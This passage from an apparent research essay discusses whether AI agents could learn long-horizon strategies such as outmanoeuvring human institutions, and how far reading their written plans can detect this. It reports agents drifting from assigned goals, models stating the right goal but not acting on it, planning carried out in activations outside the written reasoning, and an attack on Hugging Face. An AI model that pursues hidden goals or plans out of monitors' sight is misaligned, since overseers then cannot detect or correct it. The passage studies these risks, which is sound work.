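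Long-term strategy beyond what people can do may still have to be learned from reward over many attempts. This supports the first two premises in a narrower form. No text describes how to outmanoeuvre every human institution over ten years, and an agent can't practise the whole task many times. If such a strategy needs many moves that nobody has written about, and reward comes only at the end, learning it would take an impractical number of attempts. The losses that agents made over a simulated football season in KellyBench are consistent with this difficulty.

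Curricula, judges of unfinished work and simulations can all provide reward before the end of a task. Nobody knows how far this extends to politics or business, because neither has a good simulator. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that serious harm may require much less than superhuman strategy.

Finally, if an agent plans in words, people can read its plans. The estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning suggests that long tasks still depend heavily on that reasoning. In the fund simulation, agents that had drifted also tended to describe the wrong goal when asked, so their answers were a fairly good guide to their behaviour. Planning in words could therefore make long-term goal pursuit easier to detect, although it doesn't make it harder to learn.

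The evidence from the other experiments is less encouraging. Some models that Menon and colleagues tested stated the right goal but did not fully act on it. Arghal and colleagues decoded plans of several moves from a model's activations before it had written any reasoning, so some planning happens outside the text. Somebody also has to read the written plans, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of that reading to AI agents.
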